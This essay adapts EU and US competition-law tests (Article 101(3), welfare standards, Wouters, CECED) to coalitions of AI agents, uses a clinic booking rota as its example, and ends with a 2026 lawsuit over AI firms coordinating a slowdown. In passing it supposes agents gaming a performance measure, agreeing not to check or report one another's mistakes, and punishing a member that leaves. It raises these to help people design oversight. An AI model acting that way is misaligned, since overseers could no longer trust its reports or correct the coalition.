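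The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) give the fullest account of the conditions. The title uses the number that Article 101 had until 2009. These guidelines are still in force, and the Commission relies on them in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. However, their test for ancillary restraints is out of date. In 2004 the Commission accepted a restraint as ancillary if the main project would be "difficult or impossible" without it. Since *MasterCard* it has accepted only "impossible", so more restraints now need an exemption. Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 sets the burden of proof. The regulation is under revision, but MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that member states would not agree on a new text before 2027.

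| Condition in Article 101(3) | Restated for AI agents |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | The coordination produces a measured gain in the assigned task |
| Its restrictions are indispensable to that improvement | No restriction goes beyond what the gain needs |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Outsiders end up no worse off |
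| The parties cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products | Others keep room to act independently, leave or dissent |

The treaty lists the consumer condition before indispensability, but the Commission checks indispensability first because a restriction that is not indispensable is unlawful whether or not consumers were compensated for it.

This test is harder on the parties than the American rule of reason because they must prove every condition themselves, whereas in the United States the challenger must show that there is a less restrictive alternative. The parties must also meet all four conditions, so even a huge gain cannot make up for failing one.

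Harmless coalitions can also fail for lack of proof. If such a coalition has a 90% chance of proving each condition, and the chances are independent, it will prove all four $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time. In the earlier example with 70 harmless coalitions, shifting the burden of proof was worthwhile only if fewer than about 29% of them failed. Here about 34% would fail, so the shift would not be worthwhile. The first stage reduces the number of these failures, because coalitions that restrict nobody never have to prove anything.

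### A gain that others can check

The Commission rejects claimed gains that it cannot verify, so the parties have to show what the gain is, how the agreement produces it, how large and likely it is, and how and when it will be achieved. If they claim cost savings, they must estimate the amount as accurately as they reasonably can and explain how they calculated it. If they claim a better product, they must explain in detail why it is better.

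The Commission also rejects savings that come from market power. Members of a cartel sell less, so they spend less on production and advertising, but nobody else benefits. It usually rejects claims that are too indirect as well, such as the argument that an agreement will raise companies' profits, which they will then spend on research.

In *CECED*, a decision published in 2000, the parties could quantify the benefits of their agreement. Washing-machine makers and importers with over 90% of European sales had agreed to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. This limited what they could offer and was likely to raise prices at first, but new machines would use at least 15 to 20% less electricity than those of 1994. The savings came directly from the agreement, because it removed the models that used the most power. The Commission also counted the reduction in pollution, but the electricity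 savings matter most here. At the time, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, which granted the exemptions. Since 2004, companies have had to assess their own agreements and defend them if somebody objects.

A gain from cooperation should be easier to prove for AI agents than for most companies, because agents leave logs and an investigator can rerun the agents. The Commission's exclusions also carry over well. For example, it doesn't count savings that come only from reducing output, as when a cartel cuts production. Two agents that agree to stop checking each other's work save computing power in much the same way, only by doing less.

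The restated condition depends heavily on how people measure performance on the task. A coalition could report shorter waits by dropping the most difficult patients from the list. Companies can also manipulate their figures, but agents can try thousands of ways to improve a score and may find one that nobody thought to forbid. The overseer should therefore choose the measure before the agents begin to coordinate, and track whatever they could sacrifice to improve their score.

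### No more restriction than the gain needs

Both the agreement as a whole and each restriction in it must be reasonably necessary for the gain. The Commission asks whether the parties achieve more with the restriction than without it, rather than whether they would have refused to sign without it. AMN's argument that it would have been less willing to share work without the restriction would therefore not be enough on its own. The Commission accepts some restrictions that protect a large investment, though perhaps only until the investor has earned a reasonable return.

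The Commission's guidelines give the example of a soft-drinks maker with 40% of the market. Customers who account for a quarter of demand have promised to buy only from this company for five years. The company says the promise helps it predict demand and plan production. This claim would almost certainly fail, because the company could do the same by offering discounts on large or advance orders. In *CECED*, by contrast, the Commission concluded that neither an industry-wide target nor campaigns to inform buyers would achieve as much as removing the worst machines.

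Parties only have to explain why the realistic alternatives would be significantly less efficient, and the Commission will not second-guess their business judgment.

This condition needs little change for AI agents, but there is less reason to trust their judgment than a company's. A company that organises a joint project badly usually loses money. A coalition of agents may lose nothing by choosing a rule that is needlessly hard on outsiders, and it can try other rules with little effort. If an arrangement contains five separate rules, there are only 32 ways to keep or drop them, so an overseer could reasonably ask the coalition to test every combination.

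### A fair share for consumers

Consumers here are the parties' customers and anyone who later buys from those customers. The benefits that reach them must at least offset the harm the restriction does to them. The Commission looks at consumers in the market as a group, so some individuals may end up worse off.

Cost savings do not reach customers automatically. Suppose an agreement cuts production costs by 6%, but production makes up only a third of the costs on which the price depends. Even if the parties pass on the full saving, the price falls by only 2%. If the agreement also gives them enough market power to raise prices by 3%, their customers lose overall. Customers are more likely to benefit when the savings are on variable costs, such as materials, because these costs affect which output and price are most profitable. They are also more likely to benefit when the parties still face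 strong competition.

Benefits that arrive later count for less. If customers lose $L$ now and gain $B_t$ in year $t$, the benefits compensate them only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{B_t}{(1+r)^t} \geq L,$$

where the discount rate $r$ reflects inflation and lost interest. With a rate of 5%, a saving of €110 in three years is worth about €95 today, so it would not make up for a loss of €100 now.

The washing machines passed this test comfortably. The Commission estimated that buyers would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they used the machine and what they paid for electricity. For example, a hypothetical machine that costs €50 more and saves €15 a year pays for itself in 40 months, the longest period in that range. Over ten years, its savings are worth about €116 at a discount rate of 5%.

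The Commission also applies a *sliding scale*, requiring larger gains and more pass-on when the restriction of competition is greater. If the restriction is minor and the gains are substantial, it normally does not examine pass-on in detail. If the parties face little remaining competition, they normally need "extraordinarily large" cost savings. Such companies have less reason to maintain a gain or build on it, so an estimate based on the first few years may be too favourable.

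Even afterwards, it can be hard to confirm that an agreement's benefits were passed on to consumers. The Commission exempted a joint cross-Channel ferry service run by P&O and Stena Line for three years from March 1998. When the exemption came up for renewal, several passengers complained about higher fares. According to MarineLink's *EC Grants P&O, Stena Exemption* (2001), a company spokesman blamed the loss of duty-free shop income in 1999, and the Commission renewed the exemption for six years because it found no change in the market that would justify breaking up the venture. The fares alone were not enough to determine how much of the rise was due to the joint venture.

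For AI agents, the restated condition protects outsiders, who often aren't the coalition's customers. Gains for the coalition's own users can't make up for outsiders' losses. There may also be no competition to make the coalition share its gains. A ferry company may cut fares to attract passengers, but a booking agent gains nothing by shortening a stranger's wait. The coalition's rules would therefore have to require it to pass on some of its gains to outsiders, for example by offering them some of the slots it saves.

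Requiring that no outsider be worse off would be too strict, because almost any coordination leaves somebody with a less convenient appointment. It seems better to apply the condition to outsiders as a group and to look separately at anyone who suffers a large loss.

Future benefits also need to be discounted on a different basis, because waiting days don't earn interest. The bigger risk is that the agents abandon the arrangement before the benefits arrive. If there is a 2% chance of that each week, a promise to save outsiders 100 patient-days after 26 weeks amounts to an expected saving of about 59. Even if the saving arrives, the patients who gain may not be the ones who lost earlier.

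The sliding scale is still useful as a rule about evidence. A rough estimate of outsiders' loss is enough when the effect is small and reversible. If many people are affected or the harm is hard to undo, the coalition should have to offer outsiders clearly more than their estimated loss, because the estimate may have missed something.

### Room for others to act independently

The parties must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The Commission puts rivalry ahead of immediate gains because it expects rivalry to produce more gains in the long run. In one hypothetical example, four shipping companies with over 70% of a market coordinate their schedules and prices. Prices rise by 30 to 100%, but no existing competitor adds significant capacity and no new one enters the market, so the agreement fails this condition.

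An agreement can pass even when the parties have a high market share. In one example, an appliance maker with 65% of the market starts a venture with a smaller rival to produce a better motor. The venture probably passes because a major foreign manufacturer has just bought a local company and is about to enter the market. The agreement in *CECED* passed even though the makers had a combined share of over 90%, because they still competed on price, performance and brand. But an agreement that eliminates price competition can fail even if the parties still compete in other ways.

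The Commission also refuses an exemption when an agreement is an abuse of a dominant position. Under its new guidelines on such abuses, published in September, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share (Mayer Brown, *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?*, 2026).

The restatement for AI agents changes this condition more than the others, because rivalry among agents is not always desirable. Suppose each traffic light in a city has its own agent. Nobody wants the agents to compete for green time. Complete coordination would fail a literal reading of the European condition, however much it improved traffic. The restated condition could allow it, provided the city can take a junction out of the scheme and any agent can warn the operators about a problem.

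The restated condition can also be stricter than the original. Suppose three of a hundred research agents agree never to report one another's mistakes. The agreement would not eliminate competition, because the other 97 still compete with them. But it would fail the restated condition, because the three agents have given up their freedom to dissent.

A coalition of agents should not pass merely because its members can leave. A cartel's customers are no better off just because its members are free to quit. Outsiders should also be able to get what they need without the coalition.

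Members may also be free to leave in theory but not in practice, especially if they all run on the same model and none would ever leave. An investigator can test this by telling one agent to leave and watching how the others respond, much as Tran and Yu forced a seller to cut its price. If the others then push that agent's patients further back than they would have been without any rota, members are not really free to leave.

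This freedom should belong to the people the agents serve. A patient should be able to take an agent out of the rota, but this does not mean the agent may ignore its instructions whenever it disagrees with them. For an agent, dissent would mostly mean being able to report a problem to its principal or the overseer without punishment from the other agents.

European law does not exempt an agreement that eliminates competition, however large the gain. For AI agents, it makes sense to protect dissent and a way out just as firmly, because people need dissent to discover that a coalition was a mistake and a way out to undo it. But an overseer should be able to weigh a loss of independent action against the gain, since the traffic lights work better when none of them acts alone.

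### The rota under the restated conditions

The clinic's rota produces a measured gain of 2,400 patient-days, but the agents would still have to show that it came from taking turns.

It fails the condition on restrictions unless the agents can explain why leaving 40% of the slots open would be significantly less efficient.

The clearest failure is that the other 400 patients end up worse off. To compensate them, the agents would have to give back 1,200 patient-days, a third of what their own patients save. The original European condition might still be met, whether the consumers are the agents' 600 patients, who all gained, or all 1,000 patients, whose average wait fell by 2.4 days.

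The agents would have to show that the rota leaves enough room for others. Other patients can still book for themselves, although they wait longer. The agents would also have to show that a member can leave the rota without the others pushing its patients back, and that any agent can tell the administrator when a turn would delay somebody who urgently needs care.

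## Decide whose gains may offset whose losses

The clinic's rota can meet the European condition on consumers and fail the restated one on the same figures, because the two conditions protect different people. Any test that weighs benefits against harms depends on a choice of whom to protect, which competition lawyers call the choice of a welfare standard.

Under a *consumer welfare standard*, a judge looks only at what an agreement does to the buyers or other trading partners in the affected market. Under a *total welfare standard*, the judge adds up everyone's gains and losses, including the parties' own profits. Davies (2023) reports in *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement*, a paper for the OECD, that most countries use some form of consumer standard. When Davies wrote, Canada, Norway, Australia and New Zealand gave some weight to total welfare, but Canada repealed its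 efficiency defence for mergers a few weeks later. Davies adds that every country favours consumers to some extent.

### Williamson's trade-off

The economist Oliver Williamson (1968) showed how much the two standards can differ, using the example of a merger that cuts costs but also gives the merged firm the power to raise its price. The same calculation applies to an agreement between competitors.

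Suppose demand is $P = 100 - Q$, where $P$ is the price and $Q$ is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 40 to make, and competition keeps the price at 40, so buyers take 60 units and the sellers make no profit. The sellers then make an agreement that cuts the unit cost to 30 but also lets them raise the price to 50, so sales fall to 50 units.

Economists measure the buyers' position by *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With straight-line demand this is the area of a triangle, so the change is

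$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100-50)\times 50 - \tfrac{1}{2}(100-40)\times 60 = 1{,}250 - 1{,}800 = -550.$$

The sellers now earn $(50-30)\times 50 = 1{,}000$. The agreement passes a total welfare standard by 450 and fails a consumer standard by 550.

Most of the buyers' loss doesn't count under the total standard, because the extra 10 they pay on each of 50 units, 500 in all, goes to the sellers. The remaining 50 is lost because ten units that buyers valued at more than they used to cost go unsold. The sellers save 10 on each of the 50 units they still make, but a saving of just over 1 per unit, or 2.5%, would have been enough to justify the 25% price rise. In Williamson's example, which Davies quotes, a 4% saving makes up for a 20% rise. Under the consumer standard, no cost saving is enough unless the price comes back down to 40.

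The term "consumer welfare" has caused a lot of confusion. Robert Bork popularized it in a 1978 book. *Antitrust Worker Protections* (Alexander and Salop, 2023) points out that he based it on Williamson's model, which also counts the sellers' shareholders. An agreement that costs buyers 550 could therefore pass Bork's consumer welfare test. The Supreme Court borrowed the phrase a year later, but American courts have mostly kept asking whether buyers pay more.

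They have also protected people who sell to the parties. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), sugar refiners had agreed on what to pay beet growers, and the Supreme Court let the growers sue without showing that sugar buyers were worse off. Workers likewise sell their labour, but Lemley (2026) writes in *The Implications of Labor Antitrust for Merger Enforcement* that antitrust law long ignored employees and neglected them even more from the 1980s.

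### Winners who could pay

A change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off is a *Pareto improvement*. Few large changes qualify, so economists often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes this test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Williamson's sellers could pay the buyers 550 and keep 450, so their agreement passes whether or not they pay. It becomes a Pareto improvement if they do pay, but otherwise the buyers are left 550 worse off.

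The usual defence of leaving the payment out is that gains and losses even out over many decisions. A clinic patient who had a 60% chance of being in the rota and a 40% chance of being outside it could expect to save

$$0.6 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 3 = 2.4 \text{ days}.$$

Such a patient might well accept the rota in advance. But patients aren't assigned booking agents at random. The 400 without one will probably be left out of the next arrangement too, and then their losses add up.

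Alexander and Salop argue against defendants on the ground that they could compensate the people they harm. If a restraint brings more benefit than harm, the firm behind it can share the benefit with the people it hurts. A judge who refuses to excuse the harm gives the firm a reason to share. For example, a restaurant that wants its staff to stay longer could raise their wages instead of agreeing with other restaurants not to hire each other's workers. Alexander and Salop cite early research suggesting that many fast-food chains raised wages after dropping their no-poaching clauses.

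The argument works best when one party deals with both the winners and the losers and can move money between them cheaply. A restaurant, for example, deals with both its staff and its diners. But the booking agents don't deal with the 400 other patients, so someone else, most likely the administrator, would have to arrange any compensation.

### Benefits in another market

So far the buyers and sellers have been in a single market. *Cross-market offsetting* means excusing harm in one market because of a benefit in another, which often goes to different people.

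The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank* (1963). Two of the largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge. They argued that together they could compete with the New York banks for very large loans, and that the city needed a bigger bank to attract business. The Court rejected both arguments. It worried that if gains in other markets could excuse a merger, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as big as the leader.

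The Court extended this thinking to agreements in *Topco* (1972), where grocers argued that dividing territories helped them compete against the big chains. It answered that a decision to sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for more of it in another must be made by Congress, not "by private forces or by the courts".

*Alston* (2021) left open whether a benefit to one group can excuse harm to another. The NCAA defended its limits on what athletes could receive by claiming that fans prefer amateur sport. The athletes did not dispute that a benefit to fans could in principle excuse harm to athletes, so the Court assumed it could and noted that others had argued the opposite. Kaplow (2026), in *Out of Market, Out of Mind*, thinks the decision makes sense only if the Court had rejected ignoring benefits outside the market where the harm occurs. That reads too much into the decision,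 since courts often assume a point that neither side contests.

Under European law, a benefit in another market counts only if the consumers there are substantially the same as those harmed. In *MasterCard* (2014), shops bore the cost of the card system's default fee, while cardholders received much of the benefit. The Court of Justice held that benefits to cardholders could not make up for the harm to shops unless shops also gained appreciably. The U.S. Supreme Court instead counted shops and cardholders together in *American Express* (2018).

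A European-style rule would be easy to apply to the clinic. If a patient waits three days longer for an appointment but gets test results a week earlier, the gain would count against the loss because the same person has both. A shorter wait for another patient would not count.

### Should outside benefits count?

Kaplow makes the broadest case for letting one group's gains offset another's losses. In a healthy economy, workers, land and equipment keep moving to more valuable uses, and somebody usually loses when they leave. For example, a chip maker may buy land for a factory from a firm that was using it to compete in another market. If harm to any identifiable group were enough for a ban, however large the benefit to others, judges would have to forbid much of what makes economies grow. Kaplow also objects that lawyers define markets to identify which products customers treat as substitutes,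 which has nothing to do with whose welfare matters.

The second objection is better. The buyer of the land harms the seller's old customers by offering more for it, and antitrust law has never treated that as a violation. Offsetting normally becomes an issue only after a challenger has shown harm to competition itself. Kaplow's examples are more troubling for merger law, where harm in any one market can be enough to make a merger unlawful. In 2024 a judge blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit, another airline. Kaplow argues that by the same reasoning, a merger that lowered fares for nearly everyone would be unlawful if first-class passengers paid slightly more.

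Crane (2015), in *Balancing Effects Across Markets*, accepts that weighing gains in one market against losses in another is complicated. He would keep a presumption against doing so, but let a defendant overcome it with compelling evidence. Yun (2023), in *Reevaluating Out of Market Efficiencies in Antitrust*, thinks excluding gains in other markets fits digital markets especially badly, because a digital service often becomes more useful to one group as another group joins.

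Alexander and Salop would not count outside benefits, except perhaps in a few cases such as two-sided platforms. They consider it unfair to take the benefits of competition from one group to enrich another, and they think elected politicians should make such choices. They also doubt that courts can weigh the harms against the benefits well, since these may involve price, safety and quality, which have no common measure. A defendant usually has more money at stake than the people suing it, so it will spend more on experts, and the more complicated the comparison, the more that spending helps.

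The American Antitrust Institute adds that once a judge looks beyond the market where the harm occurred, there is no natural place to stop, and the judge ends up trying to model the whole economy. It also argues that a benefit that cannot be separated from the harm must "arise from" it, and so should not count. This second argument goes too far, because a benefit can be inseparable from a harm without being caused by it. A cartel's profit does come from its customers' losses, but a drug's side effects do not cure the patient, even if no one can have the cure without them.

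The Institute admits that its rule would sometimes give an absurd result. A court would have to condemn a collaboration that slightly harmed a few wealthy buyers of luxury goods, even if it greatly helped many poor workers. The Institute proposes that the federal agencies not bring such cases. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and an agency that decides not to sue has still weighed the workers' gains against the buyers' losses, with less explanation than a judge would have to give.

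Crane's presumption seems the best starting point for AI agents, with two changes. The first is to ask which groups of people gain and lose, rather than which markets. Davies suggests authorities could do this with consumers if they relax the rule, and it suits agents because their market is often unclear. The second is about who may decide that the presumption has been overcome. In *Topco*, the Supreme Court would have left that decision to Congress. The nearest equivalent at the clinic is the administrator, who is responsible for all 1,000 patients and may reasonably decide that shorter waits overall justify making some people wait three extra days. Twelve agents that each answer to 50 patients should not make that decision for the other 400.

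### What each standard does to the rota

The agents' patients gain 3,600 patient-days and the others lose 1,200. The verdict depends entirely on whose days the administrator counts.

| Whose waits count | Effect of the rota | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' 600 patients | 3,600 patient-days saved | Passes | Their average wait rose |
| All 1,000 patients, added together | 2,400 saved | Passes | The other 400 lost more than nine days each on average |
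| The other 400, as a group | 1,200 lost | Fails | Their average wait did not rise |
| Every patient separately | Some wait longer | Fails | Nobody waited longer |

An administrator who protects the 400 patients as a group can reject the rota on learning that their average wait rose, however many double bookings the agents prevented. An administrator who adds up everyone's gains and losses can approve it even if the 400 patients' average wait has risen to 28 days, because a loss of eight days each adds up to only 3,200 days. Both can decide without examining the rest of the evidence, because the standard they chose determines the outcome.

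The label a lawyer gives a group can also affect whether its losses count. The 400 patients wait 23 days whatever the lawyer calls them, but their loss normally carries no weight if they are called rivals and may decide the case if they are called the clinic's consumers.

The administrator should therefore choose the standard before the agents begin to coordinate, or at least before anyone knows which side it will favour. If a coalition could choose the standard afterwards, it would pick one that it passed.

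### What compensation would change

The natural way to compensate people at the clinic is with appointments. If the agents gave back slots worth 1,200 patient-days, both groups would wait as long as they would under the rota that leaves 40% of slots open, so the rota would pass the test that protects the others as a group. If the agents gave back 2,160 patient-days, all 1,000 patients would wait 17.6 days, and both groups would gain equally.

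Averages could still hide longer waits for some patients. The agents might return the 1,200 patient-days by moving the easiest cases far forward and leaving everyone else three days behind. Satisfying the last row of the table would require them to compensate each patient whose wait had grown. A patient who has already waited 23 days cannot get those days back, and an earlier slot next year helps only if the patient needs one. A promise of future compensation would be safer if the clinic reserved some slots from the start.

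### A unit to replace money

Days are easy to count, but adding them up assumes that a day matters equally to everyone. Suppose that 40 of the other 400 patients need care urgently and that none of the agents' patients do. If a day's delay counts $w$ times as much for those 40, the weighted loss is

$$3 \times (360 + 40w).$$

This exceeds the 3,600 patient-days gained once $w$ is greater than 21. If a doctor thought a day's delay was 30 times worse for an urgent patient than for a routine one, the rota would fail even the total standard. The result would depend more on the doctor's estimate than on anything in the agents' logs.

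People can show how much they value a slot by bidding for it with an artificial currency. Feeding America, a network of food banks, has used such a currency since 2005 to allocate donated food. Each food bank receives an allowance, which is larger if it serves more poor people, and bids for truckloads of food. At the clinic, each patient could receive the same number of points to spend on earlier appointments, and a doctor could add points for urgent cases. Bids would show how patients rank their own needs, but someone would still have to decide how many points each patient gets, and therefore how much each patient's welfare counts. Patients without an agent might also bid badly, and the agents could collude in the bidding.

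Other kinds of cooperation need different units. Hours of delay may be adequate for agents that share a computer cluster. When agents check each other's work, the relevant measure is the chance of a serious error, and saving a thousand hours may not justify a small increase in it. If there seems to be no defensible way to convert one kind of harm into another, setting a separate limit for each is more honest than inventing a total. For example, an overseer could require a coalition to save time without raising the error rate.

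### Who counts

The users and the bystanders clearly belong on the list. Nobody would leave out the 600 patients, and the only dispute about the other 400 is how much protection they should get.

The company that runs the agents corresponds to Williamson's sellers. Under a total standard its savings count, so a rota that also cut its computing bill could look better even if it saved the patients less. Whether those savings should count depends on the setting. A free clinic exists for its patients, so the administrator could sensibly ignore the company's costs except where they affect how much care the clinic can offer. In a commercial joint venture, excluding the firms' gains would ignore money that employees and pension savers eventually receive.

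Future people are easy to forget because they can't complain. Next year's patients will benefit if the agents keep double bookings low. They will suffer if the clinic comes to depend on the rota and stops maintaining a calendar of its own. Their numbers could easily exceed the present 1,000, so including them can reverse a verdict on the strength of a forecast that nobody can check yet. An administrator can at least ask whether the arrangement will be easy to undo. (Agreements that claim to protect the climate raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.)

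On some views, AI agents could have interests that matter morally. Formal definitions of collusion record an agent's gains and losses as reward, but that reward usually measures how well the agent has served someone else. An administrator who counted both a patient's shorter wait and the agent's reward for achieving it would count one benefit twice. If agents did have welfare of their own, this objection would no longer apply, but under a total standard a coalition could improve its score by running more copies of its members, without shortening any patient's wait. Twelve agents could become 12,000 in an afternoon, and their combined gains might then outweigh any loss to 400 people.

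## Decide whether safety, ethics or the environment can justify a restriction

Competitors sometimes defend a restriction they have agreed on by saying that it keeps bridges safe, keeps lawyers honest or reduces carbon emissions. These benefits often go to people who buy nothing from the parties, and the benefits may have no price. American courts mostly refuse to weigh them, while European courts will consider some of them under certain conditions.

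### The engineers and the universities

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a code of ethics that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which kept clients from comparing prices first. The Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to skimp on design and inspection, which would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. It had already refused in *Socony-Vacuum* to weigh a defence that attacked competition itself, and Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not allow such a defence either. He said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

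Safety can still matter under this decision if it helps competition work. A rule against deceptive bids, for example, may help clients compare engineers, and the Court left room for ethical rules of that kind. The engineers' ban went much further, covering simple jobs as well as complex ones and expert clients as well as inexperienced ones.

An appeals court was more receptive in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The eight Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed to give financial aid only according to need. They also met every spring to decide how much a family should pay when more than one of them had admitted the same student. The government treated this as price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not looked closely enough at MIT's defence that the agreement left more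 money for poor students.

Suppose a university has $1 million for aid and spends $300,000 of it outbidding rivals for students whose families could pay. That leaves $700,000 for students who could not otherwise attend. An agreement not to bid would free the $300,000 and give more students a real choice of university. The appeals court could count that as a benefit to competition as well as to society, whereas the engineers had only argued that competition was dangerous. The government settled with MIT soon afterwards. Congress then gave universities that admit students regardless of need a limited exemption, which expired in 2022.

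Parties can therefore rely on *Brown* only when their social aim also gives buyers something they want. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court again refused to relax the Sherman Act for restraints with social aims and told the colleges to take that argument to Congress.

A state government can also replace competition with regulation. But if it leaves the regulating to people who work in the market, a state official has to supervise them. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told dozens of non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board cited public health. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board immunity from antitrust law because no state official had reviewed its actions.

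### The Wouters line in Europe

In *Wouters* (2002), two Dutch lawyers wanted to go into partnership with accountants, which the Dutch bar prohibited. The Court of Justice accepted that the prohibition restricted competition, since some clients would have liked both services from one firm. But it held that the prohibition did not infringe what is now Article 101(1). Lawyers must be independent and keep their clients' secrets, while an accountant who audits a company may have to report what the audit finds. The bar could reasonably believe that these duties would conflict in a joint firm.

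A rule passes the *Wouters* test if it pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest, its restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing that aim, and it goes no further than necessary. The Court applied the test to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers, banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, argued that the permitted limit was so low that an athlete could exceed it by eating boar meat. The Court accepted that anti-doping rules protect fair contests and athletes' health, and found that the swimmers had not shown the limit to be disproportionate.

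The safety argument in *API*, an Italian case from 2014, was similar to the American engineers'. Italian law let a body made up mainly of industry representatives set minimum charges for road haulage, supposedly so that hauliers would not cut costs at the expense of safety. The Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but rejected the minimum charges, because limits on driving hours and checks on vehicles would protect other road users more directly.

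In *Superleague* (2023), the Court limited the *Wouters* test to agreements that are not harmful by their nature. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required their approval for any new competition between clubs, and threatened to ban clubs and players who joined a breakaway league. They ran competitions of their own and had no clear criteria for approving others. The Court held that such rules restrict competition by object, so they can be justified only if FIFA and UEFA prove the four conditions of Article 101(3). The Court applied the same limit to minimum lawyers' fees in Bulgaria in January 2024, and to FIFA's rules on players who break their contracts in October 2024.

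The two systems are therefore closer than they appear from *Wouters* alone. A European court would now probably treat the engineers' ban as a restriction by object and refuse to weigh public safety outside Article 101(3).

### Washing machines, chickens and cars

Environmental benefits can justify an agreement that restricts competition only if the agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3). One condition is that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The washing-machine makers in *CECED* could easily show this because lower electricity bills made up for the extra cost of the machines. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from less pollution was more than seven times that extra cost. It considered this enough to meet the condition even if individual buyers had gained nothing.

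The Dutch competition authority took a stricter view of the "Chicken of Tomorrow". In 2013 supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace ordinary chicken in Dutch shops by 2020 with meat from slower-growing birds that had slightly more space. The authority surveyed shoppers and found that they would pay 82 cents more per kilo for the improvements, which it expected to cost €1.46 per kilo. Shoppers would therefore lose 64 cents on each kilo, so in 2015 the authority advised that the plan probably did not qualify for an exemption. In 2020 it reported that supermarkets had switched, without the agreement, to chicken that met higher welfare standards than the plan had required.

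That outcome supports the authority's decision, but the survey measured the birds' welfare only by what shoppers would pay for it. A similar survey at the clinic would measure the harm of the other 400 patients' longer waits only by what the agents' own patients would pay to shorten them.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow this kind of survey. They also recognise *collective benefits*, which reach the public whether or not any buyer would pay for them. But the buyers must overlap substantially with the people who benefit, or belong to that group, as when drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. The buyers' own share of the benefit must also make up for the harm the agreement does them. An agreement to use sustainable cotton in clothes sold in Europe would probably fail this requirement if the cleaner water is all in the country where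 the cotton grows.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is more permissive about the climate. Under its Green Agreements Guidance, also from 2023, parties to a climate agreement can count the benefits to all consumers in the United Kingdom. Other environmental agreements have to benefit the buyers of the products concerned. Suppose an agreement costs buyers £100 million and brings the British public £400 million in environmental benefits, of which the buyers receive a tenth. The agreement can pass if the benefits come from lower carbon emissions, because the whole £400 million counts, but it fails if they come from cleaner rivers, because only the buyers' £40 million counts. The Commission would count only £40 million in both cases.

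An environmental subject does not by itself justify a restriction. In 2021 the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car clean more of its exhaust between refills. For about five years the makers had coordinated tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, even though nobody had fixed a price. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million and did not fine Daimler, which had reported the cartel.

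The washing-machine makers agreed on a minimum standard and left one another free to exceed it, while the car makers agreed on a maximum. A maximum on the quality that the parties claim to protect is strong evidence that their justification is a pretext. A minimum can also do harm, for instance if small firms cannot afford to meet it.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

The question of safety has come up again in American law, in a dispute about firms that develop AI rather than AI agents that coordinate among themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that his first step, letting outside evaluators work inside each company, needs no agreement between competitors, but his second step does. For example, companies might agree that a model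 with a certain dangerous capability must pass set tests before anyone develops it further, or they might agree to limit the computing power used in training.

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who replied that he saw no need to wait for an exemption. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

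FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming two days later. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as offering the AI companies a meeting and saying none had asked for one. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The 2014 guidance that Woodward's department was considering updating covers technical information about cyberattacks, so it does not settle whether rivals may agree on a pace.

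On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but allege that the companies agreed to do so together, which would give subscribers fewer improvements for the same money. They rely heavily on Amodei's essay and other leaders' approving replies that day. Public support for a proposal is fairly weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out, but the weeks of joint safety work give the plaintiffs something to investigate.

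The case has moved slowly. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). On 12 November, several non-profits had sued the same four companies and Meta in a state court for the opposite reason, seeking a freeze on the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

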